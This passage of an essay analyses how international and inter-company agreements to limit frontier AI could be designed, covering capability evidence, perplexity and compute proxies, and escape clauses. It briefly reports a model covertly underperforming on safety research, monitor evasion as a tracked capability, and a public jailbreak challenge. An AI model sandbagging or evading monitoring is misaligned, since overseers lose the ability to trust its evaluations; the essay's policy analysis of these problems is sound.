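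Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The company's main argument was that one developer stopping alone "could result in a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing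 development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and ask why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't.

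The company's reasoning fits the two-country game, where limiting alone is worth 0 and not limiting is worth 2. By its account, the 2023 pledge was the first half of a bargain that other companies never completed. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023 and could have reasoned the same way then, and a promise to pause restricts a company little until a model comes near the threshold. Outsiders also had no say, because the company that made the promise also judged that circumstances had changed and released itself from it. When Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause, by contrast, each had to give the other something for its consent.

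The version history on Anthropic's website lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing what had changed. Publishing these copies lets the public see every change but doesn't give it a way to prevent one.

### When rewriting is an improvement

A ban on renegotiation would be costly too. If the three licence cases, with possible gains of 7, 2 and 2, are equally likely, the average possible gain is about 3.67. With the price permanently fixed at 8, the parties would gain only 2.33 on average. The freedom to change the price is therefore worth about 1.33, more than a third of the possible gain. The parties should give it up only if a ban would lead to investments worth more than that.

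The case for flexibility is probably stronger with AI. If several countries cap the computing power used for training and a laboratory finds a way round the cap, every country that wants the limits to work will want new terms. Hart and Moore say in a footnote that some changes to a contract are desirable but may be difficult to specify in advance.

Two countries can allow most terms to be changed by mutual consent and still protect the penalties, because a country harmed by a breach will not agree to waive a penalty it gains from. But consent is a weak safeguard for a country that has already made an investment it cannot recover, such as closing its laboratories.

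A waiting period would help with that. If new terms took effect only 90 days after both sides signed, a party under pressure would have time to look for alternatives. The parties would also have time to learn what had happened. Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, came out nine weeks after the announcement. But if the old terms allowed a company to release a dangerous model, the company could keep selling it for those 90 days.

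## What can be proved about an AI system's abilities

Message games work only if what the parties want depends on the truth, and in agreements to limit AI it often doesn't. A developer wants its model to get a low rating however strong the model is, because a low rating brings fewer restrictions. Its rival always wants that model to get a high rating. Offers and fines alone can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, so somebody has to produce evidence.

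Evidence doesn't have to settle the matter by itself, because a judge can combine partial proof with the parties' reports. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, worked out what a judge can learn this way. They study hard evidence, meaning a document or demonstration that exists only in some states of the world and so rules out the others. For example, if a model breaks into a well-defended network while an arbitrator watches, the arbitrator can rule out every state in which the model lacks that ability.

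### Low, middle and high

Suppose company A is developing a model and has agreed with company B that restrictions on the model will depend on how well it can attack computer networks. A low rating brings no restrictions, a middle rating some, and a high rating strict ones. After months of joint testing, both companies know how capable the model is, but their arbitrator doesn't. A can run the model at the hearing.

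| True level | Strongest possible demonstration | Levels it rules out | Levels it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | None | Low, middle, high |
| Middle | Breaks into a small office network | Low | Middle, high |
| High | Breaks into a hardened company network | Low, middle | High |

A demonstration can prove that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but nothing can prove that its ability goes no higher. If the model fails to break into the hardened network, it may lack the ability, or A may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

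In 2012 Ben-Porath and Lipman proposed a condition, measurability, that determines which levels an agreement can distinguish. An agreement can set different terms for two states of the world only if the evidence available to at least one party differs between those states. The table meets this condition because each level has a different set of possible demonstrations. If A could demonstrate only the hardened break-in, the arbitrator could not tell low from middle, and the agreement would have to treat them alike, though it could still set separate terms for high.

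Banerjee and colleagues prove that measurability is sufficient as well as necessary. In their mechanism, each party names a level and submits its evidence, and the judge applies fines fixed in advance. In every equilibrium, the parties name the true level and nobody pays a fine. The result holds whatever the parties want, as long as the judge knows an upper limit on the stakes. It also holds when the evidence is one-sided, as in the table, and when only one party has evidence.

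### Catching three kinds of lie

Their proof sorts lies by who could disprove them. Suppose the true level is middle and only A can run the model.

| Lie | Who could disprove it | Kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| B claims "low" | A, by showing the small break-in | Refutable by others |
| A claims "low" | Only A | Refutable only by the liar |
| Either claims "high" | Nobody | Not refutable |

The unit of money is large enough that the ruling makes a difference of less than one unit to either company. The arbitrator rules according to the level that A names.

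If one company disproves the other's claim, the other pays it a fine of 5. B therefore never claims "low", since A would demonstrate the small break-in and collect the fine. The fine also prevents the two from agreeing to say "low" together, because A could gain 5 by breaking the agreement and disproving B's claim.

Nobody can disprove a claim of "high", but if it were true, A could break into the hardened network. A company is therefore fined 2 when its claim lacks a demonstration that would be possible if the claim were true. An honest B would also be fined if A refused to demonstrate anything. So whenever a claim lacks support, each company pays a further charge, which is 1 if it demonstrates nothing, 2/3 if it shows the small break-in and 1/3 if it shows the hardened one. Giving a demonstration doesn't hurt A, because the ruling follows the level A names, so A does best to show everything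 it can.

The remaining lie, and the one A most wants to tell, is "low". If A claims "low" while B claims "middle", A shows the small break-in to avoid the further charge, and this supports B's claim. A must then pay 1, because the two claims imply different things about what A can demonstrate. The lie gains A less than 1, so A says "middle".

The result holds only if both companies know the level and each knows that the other knows. The largest fine is five times the most that the ruling could be worth, so if a strict rating would cost A $10 billion, the contract must include a possible fine of $50 billion for A. With three or more parties, the fines can be arbitrarily small if the judge may use a lottery. Each party must also be able to present all its evidence at once. If presenting it is costly, the method still works as long as the judge knows an upper limit on the cost and sets the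 fines accordingly. That limit is hard to estimate when a demonstration would show a competitor how an attack works.

### Who gets to run the model

In this scheme some of the money leaves both companies, so they would rather cancel the fines between themselves, as the developer and the licensee would in the licence game. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also ask when a contract between two parties can survive renegotiation. For every pair of levels with different terms, one of these must be true:

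- One company can disprove each level when the other level is the true one.
- Both companies can disprove one of the levels when the other is true, and neither can do the reverse.

Demonstrations can only rule out lower levels of ability, so no company can meet the first condition, and both companies must be able to run the model. Suppose only A can run it. A says "low" and shows nothing, while B says "middle". The arbitrator would see the same thing whether the level was middle and A was hiding it, or the level was low and B was making up its claim. Any payment from A to B that punishes A for hiding the ability would therefore reward B for inventing it. If B can run the model too, the arbitrator can ask B to prove its claim.

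The condition is strict because it has to work whatever the parties want. When everybody knows that B wants a high rating, a simpler rule can set the rating at the highest level B demonstrates. B will show as much as it can, and it can't show more than the model can do. B would need to use A's model for a few weeks, though, and A may well refuse to give a competitor that access. A neutral laboratory could do the work instead if the contract paid it more for finding a higher level.

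Contracts that sell ability avoid this difficulty. A developer that charges more for a stronger model wants to show how strong it is, and it has the model to test. OpenAI was in a similar position under the AGI clause, since it would have gained from a finding that it had built AGI. Under an agreement to limit AI, by contrast, the company that has the evidence would like to hide it.

### What a test score proves

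A real test gives a score that depends on the tester's choices, whereas in the table a demonstration either exists or doesn't. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. If two companies had agreed on restrictions for any model that scored above 90%, each could have brought the arbitrator a genuine result in its favour.

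The set-up includes the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and a tester who tunes this software gets better results. Because of this effect, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each of its tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research, one for ordinary set-ups and one for optimised ones.

An agreement can fix the set-up in advance, but then the developer will argue for one that suits its models badly. It would be safer to count the best score that anyone achieves within an agreed budget. Under that rule, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, unless the adapted software did part of the reasoning itself, which the arbitrator would need an expert to check.

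Failures prove much less than successes. An arbitrator who watched one attempt by a model that succeeds three times in ten, as Claude Mythos Preview did on a simulated network, would probably see it fail. A model that succeeds on 26% of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a 1% success rate with the same confidence, testers would have to watch about 300 failures in a row, and a 1% success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. These calculations also assume that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research, so a low score may not mean low ability.

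Outsiders may also succeed where the appointed testers failed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test of how well one AI system resisted attempts to get harmful answers from it. The testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

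Some tests also become too easy to distinguish among the strongest models. On MMLU, a broad exam published in 2020, the best model of the time scored 43.9%, while GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. An arbitrator with only an MMLU score could distinguish low ability from middle but not middle from high. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing their models partly by pointing to an upper bound on the risk. A test on which models already score near the maximum can't establish that bound.

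### Abilities that nobody has found

Sometimes the developer doesn't know the true level either. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, discusses the company's coming models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He expects "further transformative capabilities" soon and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The parties can't observe an ability that nobody has found, and neither fines nor evidence can get them to reveal it.

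An agreement can still cover such an ability if its restrictions start when somebody demonstrates it, for example by showing that the model can break into a hardened network. A developer that never tests for the ability would never trigger the restrictions, so the agreement must also require testing or give outsiders the right to test.

More often, the developer knows what its models can do and its rivals don't. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a chart of its models' abilities, including three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Competitors learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

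### Proxies: compute and perplexity

When nobody can prove an AI system's ability, the parties can write a proxy into the contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their $100 billion profit test. Test scores can also serve as proxies. The most popular proxy among countries is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Chips and electricity are hard to hide, and inspectors can measure them without seeing the model.

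But training compute is becoming a weaker measure of ability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that restricted only larger training runs would not have covered them. Finke likewise argues that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

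Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November, proposed perplexity as a shared measure instead. A language model reads a text and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gave one piece of text a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, and on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely pieces. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the pretraining loss, the quantity developers reduce in the first stage of training.

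Pachocki believes surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on perplexity, and expects them as log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.7. If that is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 2, so the model gives the right next piece of text a probability of about one half. AI developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

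On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

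There is a good case for basing limits on perplexity rather than compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, who thinks perplexity is directionally much better because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would catch a developer that trained a stronger model on the same chips.

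### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it learns by trial and reward to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the index of overall ability that Kaplan uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz found something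 similar in OpenAI's chart. Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have let GPT-5.2 through.

Developers could also cheat very easily. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed as capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns every Z in the text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

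Perplexity therefore has the same weakness as the demonstrations in the table. A low figure, measured on text written after training ended, is good evidence that a model predicts well. But a high figure rules out very little, so it doesn't give the parties the evidence they need that a model is still below a limit.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because they differ in how they split text into tokens, the pieces that models read. Suppose two equally good models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on it is 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. The parties could correct for this by measuring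 perplexity per character, if they also agreed on the text.

### Effort follows the measure

The third drawback Kaplan raises is that if an agreement limits only the first stage of training, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

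In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Their best-known example is teachers, who might neglect pupils' curiosity if their pay depended on test scores. They concluded that a fixed wage is sometimes better than any bonus.

In a made-up example, a developer has 100 staff-days to make its model safer. A day spent on problems that an official safety test covers adds 2 points to the score and reduces the real danger by 1. A day spent looking for unknown problems adds nothing to the score and reduces the danger by 3. Without a payment tied to the score, the engineers split their time evenly, which gives a score of 100 and cuts the danger by 200. If a contract pays the developer for each point, they spend every day on problems the test covers. The score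 doubles to 200, but the danger falls by only 100, so the model is less safe than it would have been without the payment.

A limit on perplexity would have a similar effect, because developers would move their staff and chips to whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov estimates that ability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year among 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best such models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. On these figures, a limit on perplexity would leave about 52% of the progress in place (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so it would at most halve the pace.

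Ivanov doesn't know whether this result applies to the leading companies' private models, or to a world with a cap. The developers in the sample were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap they would have put more effort into the second stage, so the slowdown would probably be smaller than estimated. Halving the pace might still be valuable to the parties, and Ivanov suggests it could even be the right amount. But they would be wrong to assume that a fixed perplexity means a fixed level of ability.

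### Accurate or easy to check

The measures that are easiest to prove tend to be further from what the parties care about. Finke describes this trade-off for treaties that cap computing power and have to specify when the cap may rise. Finke rates several candidate conditions on accuracy, meaning that a condition would be met only when the danger had really fallen, and on verifiability, meaning that there would be no doubt about whether the countries had met it.

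| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium |
| A country declares extraordinary events | Low | Low |

None of them rates high on both. These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but the reasoning is sound. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try hard to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose, and expects opponents of AI to try to keep it from being met. For example, someone who wanted the cap to stay could deliberately cause an AI-related incident.

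Finke would like agreements to restrict dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself or carry out cyberattacks on its own, but finds that nobody yet has a definition of ability levels that people couldn't get around. For now Finke prefers a limit on something countable, with a procedure for changing it.

Kaplan's answer is to use several measures at once. Besides loss, Anthropic would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. If crossing the line on any one measure were enough to trigger the limits, a developer that wanted to hide a strong model would have to distort all four. This rule would also produce more false alarms. If each measure gives a false alarm one year in ten, independently of the others, at least one of the four will do so in about 34% of years. Requiring all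 four to cross the line would almost eliminate false alarms, but a developer would then have to distort only one.

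## Paying to escape: the Rosendorff–Milner model

Developers can distort test scores, compute counts and perplexity figures, so an agreement that relies on them needs someone to settle disputes about them. An escape clause can work without these measurements, because a country that uses it doesn't have to prove its reasons, only accept a penalty large enough to hurt. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, worked out when such a clause keeps an agreement from collapsing.

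Rosendorff and Milner were writing about trade. Under the escape clause in GATT, the main trade agreement of the post-war decades, a government could bring back a trade barrier when imports were seriously injuring one of its industries, but it owed the exporting countries compensation. In the sample of treaties studied in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), 19% had an escape clause, while 70% let a country withdraw.

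### Two governments and a trade barrier

In the model, two countries trade one good, and each has a single firm that makes it. One government sets a trade barrier t and the other sets t*. The first government's payoff for the year is

W = CS(t) + γΠ(t, t*) + tM(t).

CS(t) is the benefit to the country's consumers, which falls as its own barrier rises. Π is its firm's profit, which rises with its own barrier and falls with the other country's. The last term is tariff revenue. The weight γ measures how much political pressure the firm can apply. It takes a new random value each year, separately for each country. A price shock or a new technology might raise it. Each government knows its own current γ but not the other's, and neither knows any future value.

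If the two governments choose the barriers that are best for them jointly, each gets P. If each government chooses its barrier selfishly, each gets N. If one government raises its barrier alone, it gets D and the other gets S. The payoffs are ordered D > P > N > S, like the payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0 in the game about limiting AI.

The gain from defecting is B = D − P, and it grows with γ. If any defection ends cooperation for good, as in the earlier game, a country resists a gain of B only when B is less than what it would lose later, which is (P − N) × δ/(1 − δ). The agreement has to survive the strongest temptation that can occur, so it holds only if

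δ > max B / (P − N + max B).

With the numbers of the AI game, this formula gives the thresholds found earlier, 1/3 in ordinary years and 5/7 in a surprise year.

The model leaves one problem unresolved, which is that the jointly best barriers depend on both values of γ, and neither government knows both. This matters less for AI if the agreement defines "limit" the same way regardless of the pressure a government is under.

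### A third move

The escape clause gives each country a third option besides cooperating and defecting. A country that escapes raises its barrier as a defector would, visibly pays a price k, and goes back to cooperating the next year. The other country doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day. A country that raises its barrier without paying has defected, and cooperation ends permanently.

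Each government then cooperates when B is smaller than k and escapes when B is larger, as long as k is no higher than a critical price K. At K, a country is indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and defecting without paying but losing the agreement. If k is above K, it defects when a large shock comes. Proposition 1 of the paper is that when both countries follow this rule, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour.

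The escape clause works because it limits the temptation to defect. However large its shock, a country that could escape by paying k saves only k by defecting instead. Without a clause, a shock worth 100 would break the agreement between any two countries whose discount factor was below 100/102, or about 0.98. With one, the country pays k, gains the 100 and returns to the agreement the next year.

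### Surprises worth 14

In the 5, 4, 2, 0 game with a discount factor of 0.8, suppose that each country has a one in ten chance of a surprise each year, independently of the other. In a surprise year, defecting alone pays 14 instead of 5, so B is 10. Without an escape clause, the threshold is 10/12, about 0.83. This is above the discount factor, so the agreement would collapse the first time either country had a surprise. At least one country has a surprise in 19% of years, so the agreement would last about five years on average. Counting the good years and the collapse, it is worth the same to each country as a steady 3.43 a year.

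With an escape clause, each country limits in ordinary years and pays k to escape in surprise years.

| Who has a surprise this year | Chance | Payoff to one country |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 4 |
| Only this country | 0.09 | 14 − k |
| Only its rival | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both | 0.01 | 2 − k |

On average each country gets 3.24 + 1.26 + 0 + 0.02 − 0.1k, or 4.52 − 0.1k a year.

To find K, compare paying with defecting in a surprise year. Defecting saves k now. From next year on, it costs the country the difference between 4.52 − 0.1k and 2. At a discount factor of 0.8, a loss of 1 in every later year is worth 4 today, so the country pays if

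k ≤ 4 × (2.52 − 0.1k), which gives k ≤ 7.2.

The price must also be high enough to stop a country from escaping in an ordinary year. By escaping in such a year, a country gains 1 if its rival is limiting, which happens nine years in ten, and 2 if its rival is escaping too. The average gain is 1.1, so any price from 1.1 to 7.2 sustains the agreement.

Rosendorff and Milner overstate their result when they claim that, with a low enough price, cooperation can survive at any discount factor. Their proof discounts the value of leaving the agreement by a year but not the value of staying in it. In this example, that would put K at about 9.7. With the same discount on both, no price sustains cooperation when the discount factor is below about 0.31. This threshold is still far below the 0.83 that the countries would need without an escape clause, and slightly below the one third that they needed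 when there were no surprises.

### How high to set the price

The countries bargain over k before the game begins. They are identical in the model, so they want the same k. They choose the k that gives both the highest value, or K if that k is above K (Proposition 2).

| Price k | In an ordinary year | In a surprise year | Value per year to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escape | Escape | 1.50 |
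| 1.1 | Limit | Escape | 4.41 |
| 4 | Limit | Escape | 4.12 |
| 7.2 | Limit | Escape | 3.80 |
| 10 | Limit | Defect, which ends the agreement | 3.43 |

Rosendorff and Milner describe this as a trade-off between rigidity and stability. When the price of escaping is low, no shock drives a country out of the agreement, but the countries escape so often that the agreement restrains them less. With a price of 0.5, both escape every year and do worse than with no agreement. When the price is high, the countries keep their promises in more years, until a shock makes one of them break the agreement altogether.

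A sensible negotiator would probably ask for a price above 1.1, even though that looks like the best price in the table. At any price k below 2, a country that expects its rival to escape would rather escape too, since it would get 2 − k instead of 0. If each country came to expect the other to escape, both would escape every year. A price of 2 or slightly more removes this danger and lowers each country's payoff by only about 0.1 a year.

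Surprises also vary in size. A surprise that makes defecting worth 3 more to one country takes 4 from its rival, leaving the two worse off in total. At a price of 1.1, the country would still escape. At a price of 4, it would stay, but it would escape if the gain were 10. Rosendorff and Milner note that this is close to what lawyers call efficient breach, in which breaking a contract can be better than keeping it if the party that breaks it pays the right damages.

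In the model, nobody receives the payment. If it went to the other country, as compensation does in trade, each country would pay 0.1k a year on average and receive the same amount. The agreement would then be worth 4.52 at any price that worked, and K would rise to about 10.1.

Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to sign. James Fearon had argued that the longer governments expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, because they will be stuck with the result. A country that can escape is less tied to the terms, so it has less reason to bargain hard. The two countries also don't know which of them future shocks will favour, so neither has much reason to hold out for better terms. That part of the argument is weaker for AI, because a country with a clear lead has a fair idea of which side the next shock will favour.

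### What the other country has to see

The political pressure in the model is private. When a government escapes, its rival never learns how strong the pressure was, and no court or panel rules on whether it was strong enough. The rival only needs to see that the government has suspended its obligations and paid. The agreement can therefore allow for pressure that is neither observable nor verifiable.

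A country pays k only if the year's escape is worth more than k to it, just as a licensee in the licence game bought at 12 only if the licence was worth 14 to it. Two companies with a clause like this would not have needed to argue over whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap or only a few months ahead of trend. Either could have paid to stop complying for a while, and the payment would have shown that it took the matter seriously.

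Below K, nobody has to force a country to pay, either, because it wants the agreement to continue. Rosendorff and Milner see the international institution as a source of information, which checks that an escaping country has paid and tells the others. Checking for payment is much easier than rating an AI system.

A country that uses the escape clause must still suffer a real loss. A government loses nothing by moving money into a fund it controls. It could instead forfeit a deposit held by a third country's central bank, or shut some of its data centres for six months, which inspectors could confirm from the centres' electricity use. In trade the loss can be partly political, because a government that protects one industry may have to open another to imports.

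An escape is easier to hide in AI than in trade, because exporters notice a new tariff at once but a secret training run might go unnoticed. A country with a surprise can pay k to escape openly, or cheat and hope not to be caught. In the example, it prefers to pay 1.1 openly if the chance of being caught is at least 11%. At a price of 4 the chance must be at least 47%, and at 7.2 it must be 100%. Countries with poor inspections should therefore choose a low price, even though that leads to more escapes.

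The price k also depends on the threat never to cooperate again, which both countries would be tempted to drop when they had to carry it out. Suppose instead that a country that escapes without paying has to limit alone for one year, the penalty that the injured side is glad to carry out. That year would lose it 4.52 − 0.1k, which is worth 0.8 times as much today, so it pays only if k is at most about 3.3. A price between 2 and 3.3 would avoid both problems.

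### Gains that last

So far, the surprise in the example has behaved like the political shock in the model. It raises the gain from defecting for one year, hits each country independently, and leaves the game unchanged afterwards. A jump in what AI can do may have none of these properties.

Suppose one country develops a system that permanently makes limiting less attractive, so that defecting alone is worth 14 to it every year. At a price of 1.1, it escapes every year and gets 12.9. Its rival gets 0 in each year that the rival limits, and 0.9 if the rival escapes as well. The rival would get 2 with no agreement, so it leaves, and then both countries get 2. Raising the price doesn't help, because the first country will keep paying as long as an escape is worth the price, and a rival that receives none of the money still averages less than 2.

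A rival may wait if it expects the escape to end. At a discount factor of 0.8, a payoff of 4 a year that starts in three years is worth slightly more than 2 a year from today, but if it starts in four years it is worth less. So the rival would wait through three years of escape but not four. However, a payment shows only that the gain this year exceeds k, not how long the gain will last, and a country that intends to escape permanently has a strong incentive to call it an emergency.

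*Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell 2008) studies a similar problem among firms that secretly fix prices. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rivals', and a high or low cost tends to persist. The firms want the one with the lowest cost to serve the market, but each wants the others to believe its own cost is lowest. In an earlier version, Athey (2004) reported that if costs never change, the firms are patient, and costs follow a fairly common kind of distribution, the firms do best by charging the same price and splitting the market equally, whatever their costs. In a simpler case with two possible costs, they can do as well as if they knew each other's costs, but only if they are patient compared with how long a cost lasts. By analogy, countries should let each other escape for short-lived private advantages but not for lasting ones.

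If the escaping country compensates its rival, the agreement can survive even when the gain from escaping is permanent. A country that earns 14 a year by not limiting its AI can pay its rival 5 and keep 9, and both do better than the 4 each would get by limiting together. But the paying country would no longer be limiting its AI at all, so if the agreement was meant to keep the technology under control, it would remain in force without serving that purpose.

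### Leads, spread and danger

A single year's escape can also have lasting effects. A government can lower a tariff and restore roughly the trade it had before, but a country that trains a powerful model during its escape year still has the model when the year is over. Even if it switches the model off, it can switch it back on later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, addresses this problem when a country leaves for good, by requiring it to remove its large chip clusters under supervision.

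Suppose a year of unrestricted training under the escape clause gives a country a lead worth x in every later year, at its rival's expense. At a discount factor of 0.8, that lead is worth 4x in total, so the price of escape must be at least 1.1 + 4x to stop escapes in ordinary years. The upper limit on the price, K, is still 7.2, because defecting gives the same lead as escaping and later leads are equally likely to go either way. A workable price therefore exists only if x is at most about 1.5. If x is 2, for example, the price would have to be at least 9.1, which is above the limit, so no price can sustain the agreement.

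Surprises in AI also spread. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models whose parameters anyone can download have trailed the leading closed models by four months on average. In October the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Rosendorff and Milner remark in a footnote that their central result would hold if the shocks were correlated, and in the example it does, but only narrowly. If surprises always struck both countries in the same year, both would escape together and each would get 2 − k. This would work without trouble only at prices between 1 and 2. At a higher price, a country that expected its rival to escape would rather limit and get 0, so the two would have to settle which of them escaped first.

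When a new ability spreads fast, any one country's advantage is temporary, which helps. But the spread can also change how much limiting together is worth. Suppose that value falls from 4 to 3 for each country once outsiders have the ability, and nothing else changes. The price must now lie between 2 and 4.9. A price of 6, which was well within the range when the countries signed, would make a country leave at its next surprise. The negotiators would have to reset the price after every large advance, when they are least likely to agree on one.

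One country may also face surprises more often than the other. Finke assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example, a country that never had a surprise would keep to the limits only if its rival escaped in at most about 41% of years. The model treats the countries as identical. Rosendorff and Milner leave unequal countries for later work, but they note that the country better able to absorb shocks would want a higher price for escaping.

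The hardest objection is that escape clauses permit deviation "precisely when treaty compliance is needed most", as Helfer writes in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. In trade, that means a few years of expensive shoes or steel. With AI, the year when a country most wants to escape may be the year when a new system is most likely to do serious harm, to its rival and to everybody else. A price that reflected the harm would have to be very high, but K is 7.2 in the example, and a country charged more than that would break the agreement instead. The escape price can't be higher than the future of the agreement is worth, so it can't stop an escape that threatens more harm than that.

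### Surprises that still fit

Some surprises come close to meeting the model's conditions. Epoch AI reports that the AI model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Suppose a wave of such attacks hits one country's hospitals, and its government wants to run a restricted AI model for six weeks to find and repair the flaws. The need is urgent and ends when the repairs are finished, and the government can see it much better than its rival can. Repaired hospitals do not threaten the rival. The government would announce the escape, pay, run the AI model and shut it down, and inspectors would check that the data centre was idle.

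A temporary shortage of some input would fit too, for instance if a fire at a power station left a country unable to run the monitoring equipment the agreement required. A pandemic is a harder case, because both countries would probably want to use a restricted model for drug research at the same time, and the price would have to be low enough for both to pay.

These cases all involve using an existing model or briefly suspending a duty. Escape clauses are poorly suited to training a stronger model, even one a country needs for an emergency, because the model outlasts the emergency. An agreement could let countries pay to escape limits on temporary use but keep strict limits on training with no escape. Negotiators would then lose much of the flexibility they want for capability surprises, since the surprise is often a new model.

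### Why arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses

Rosendorff and Milner point out that arms control agreements often lack escape clauses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles don't seem to have a clause allowing temporary suspension. Some let a country withdraw after giving notice, and some expire on a fixed date.

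Their explanation is that leaders face less domestic uncertainty in arms control than in trade. The public and interest groups are less organised, and the group that matters most, the military, may sit in on the negotiations and shape the treaty. Sudden pressure to cheat is therefore rarer. They partly reason backwards, taking the missing clauses as a sign that uncertainty is low, and they test neither claim.

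If Rosendorff and Milner are right, an AI agreement needs an escape clause more than a missile treaty does. AI companies are large, well organised and rich, and their governments could come under sudden pressure to let them carry on, much as governments do when a steel industry is losing jobs. But missile treaties may instead lack escape clauses because the gains from a suspension would last. A country that suspended a missile treaty for a year could build missiles and keep them, so its rival would have had little reason to tolerate the suspension, whatever penalty the country accepted.

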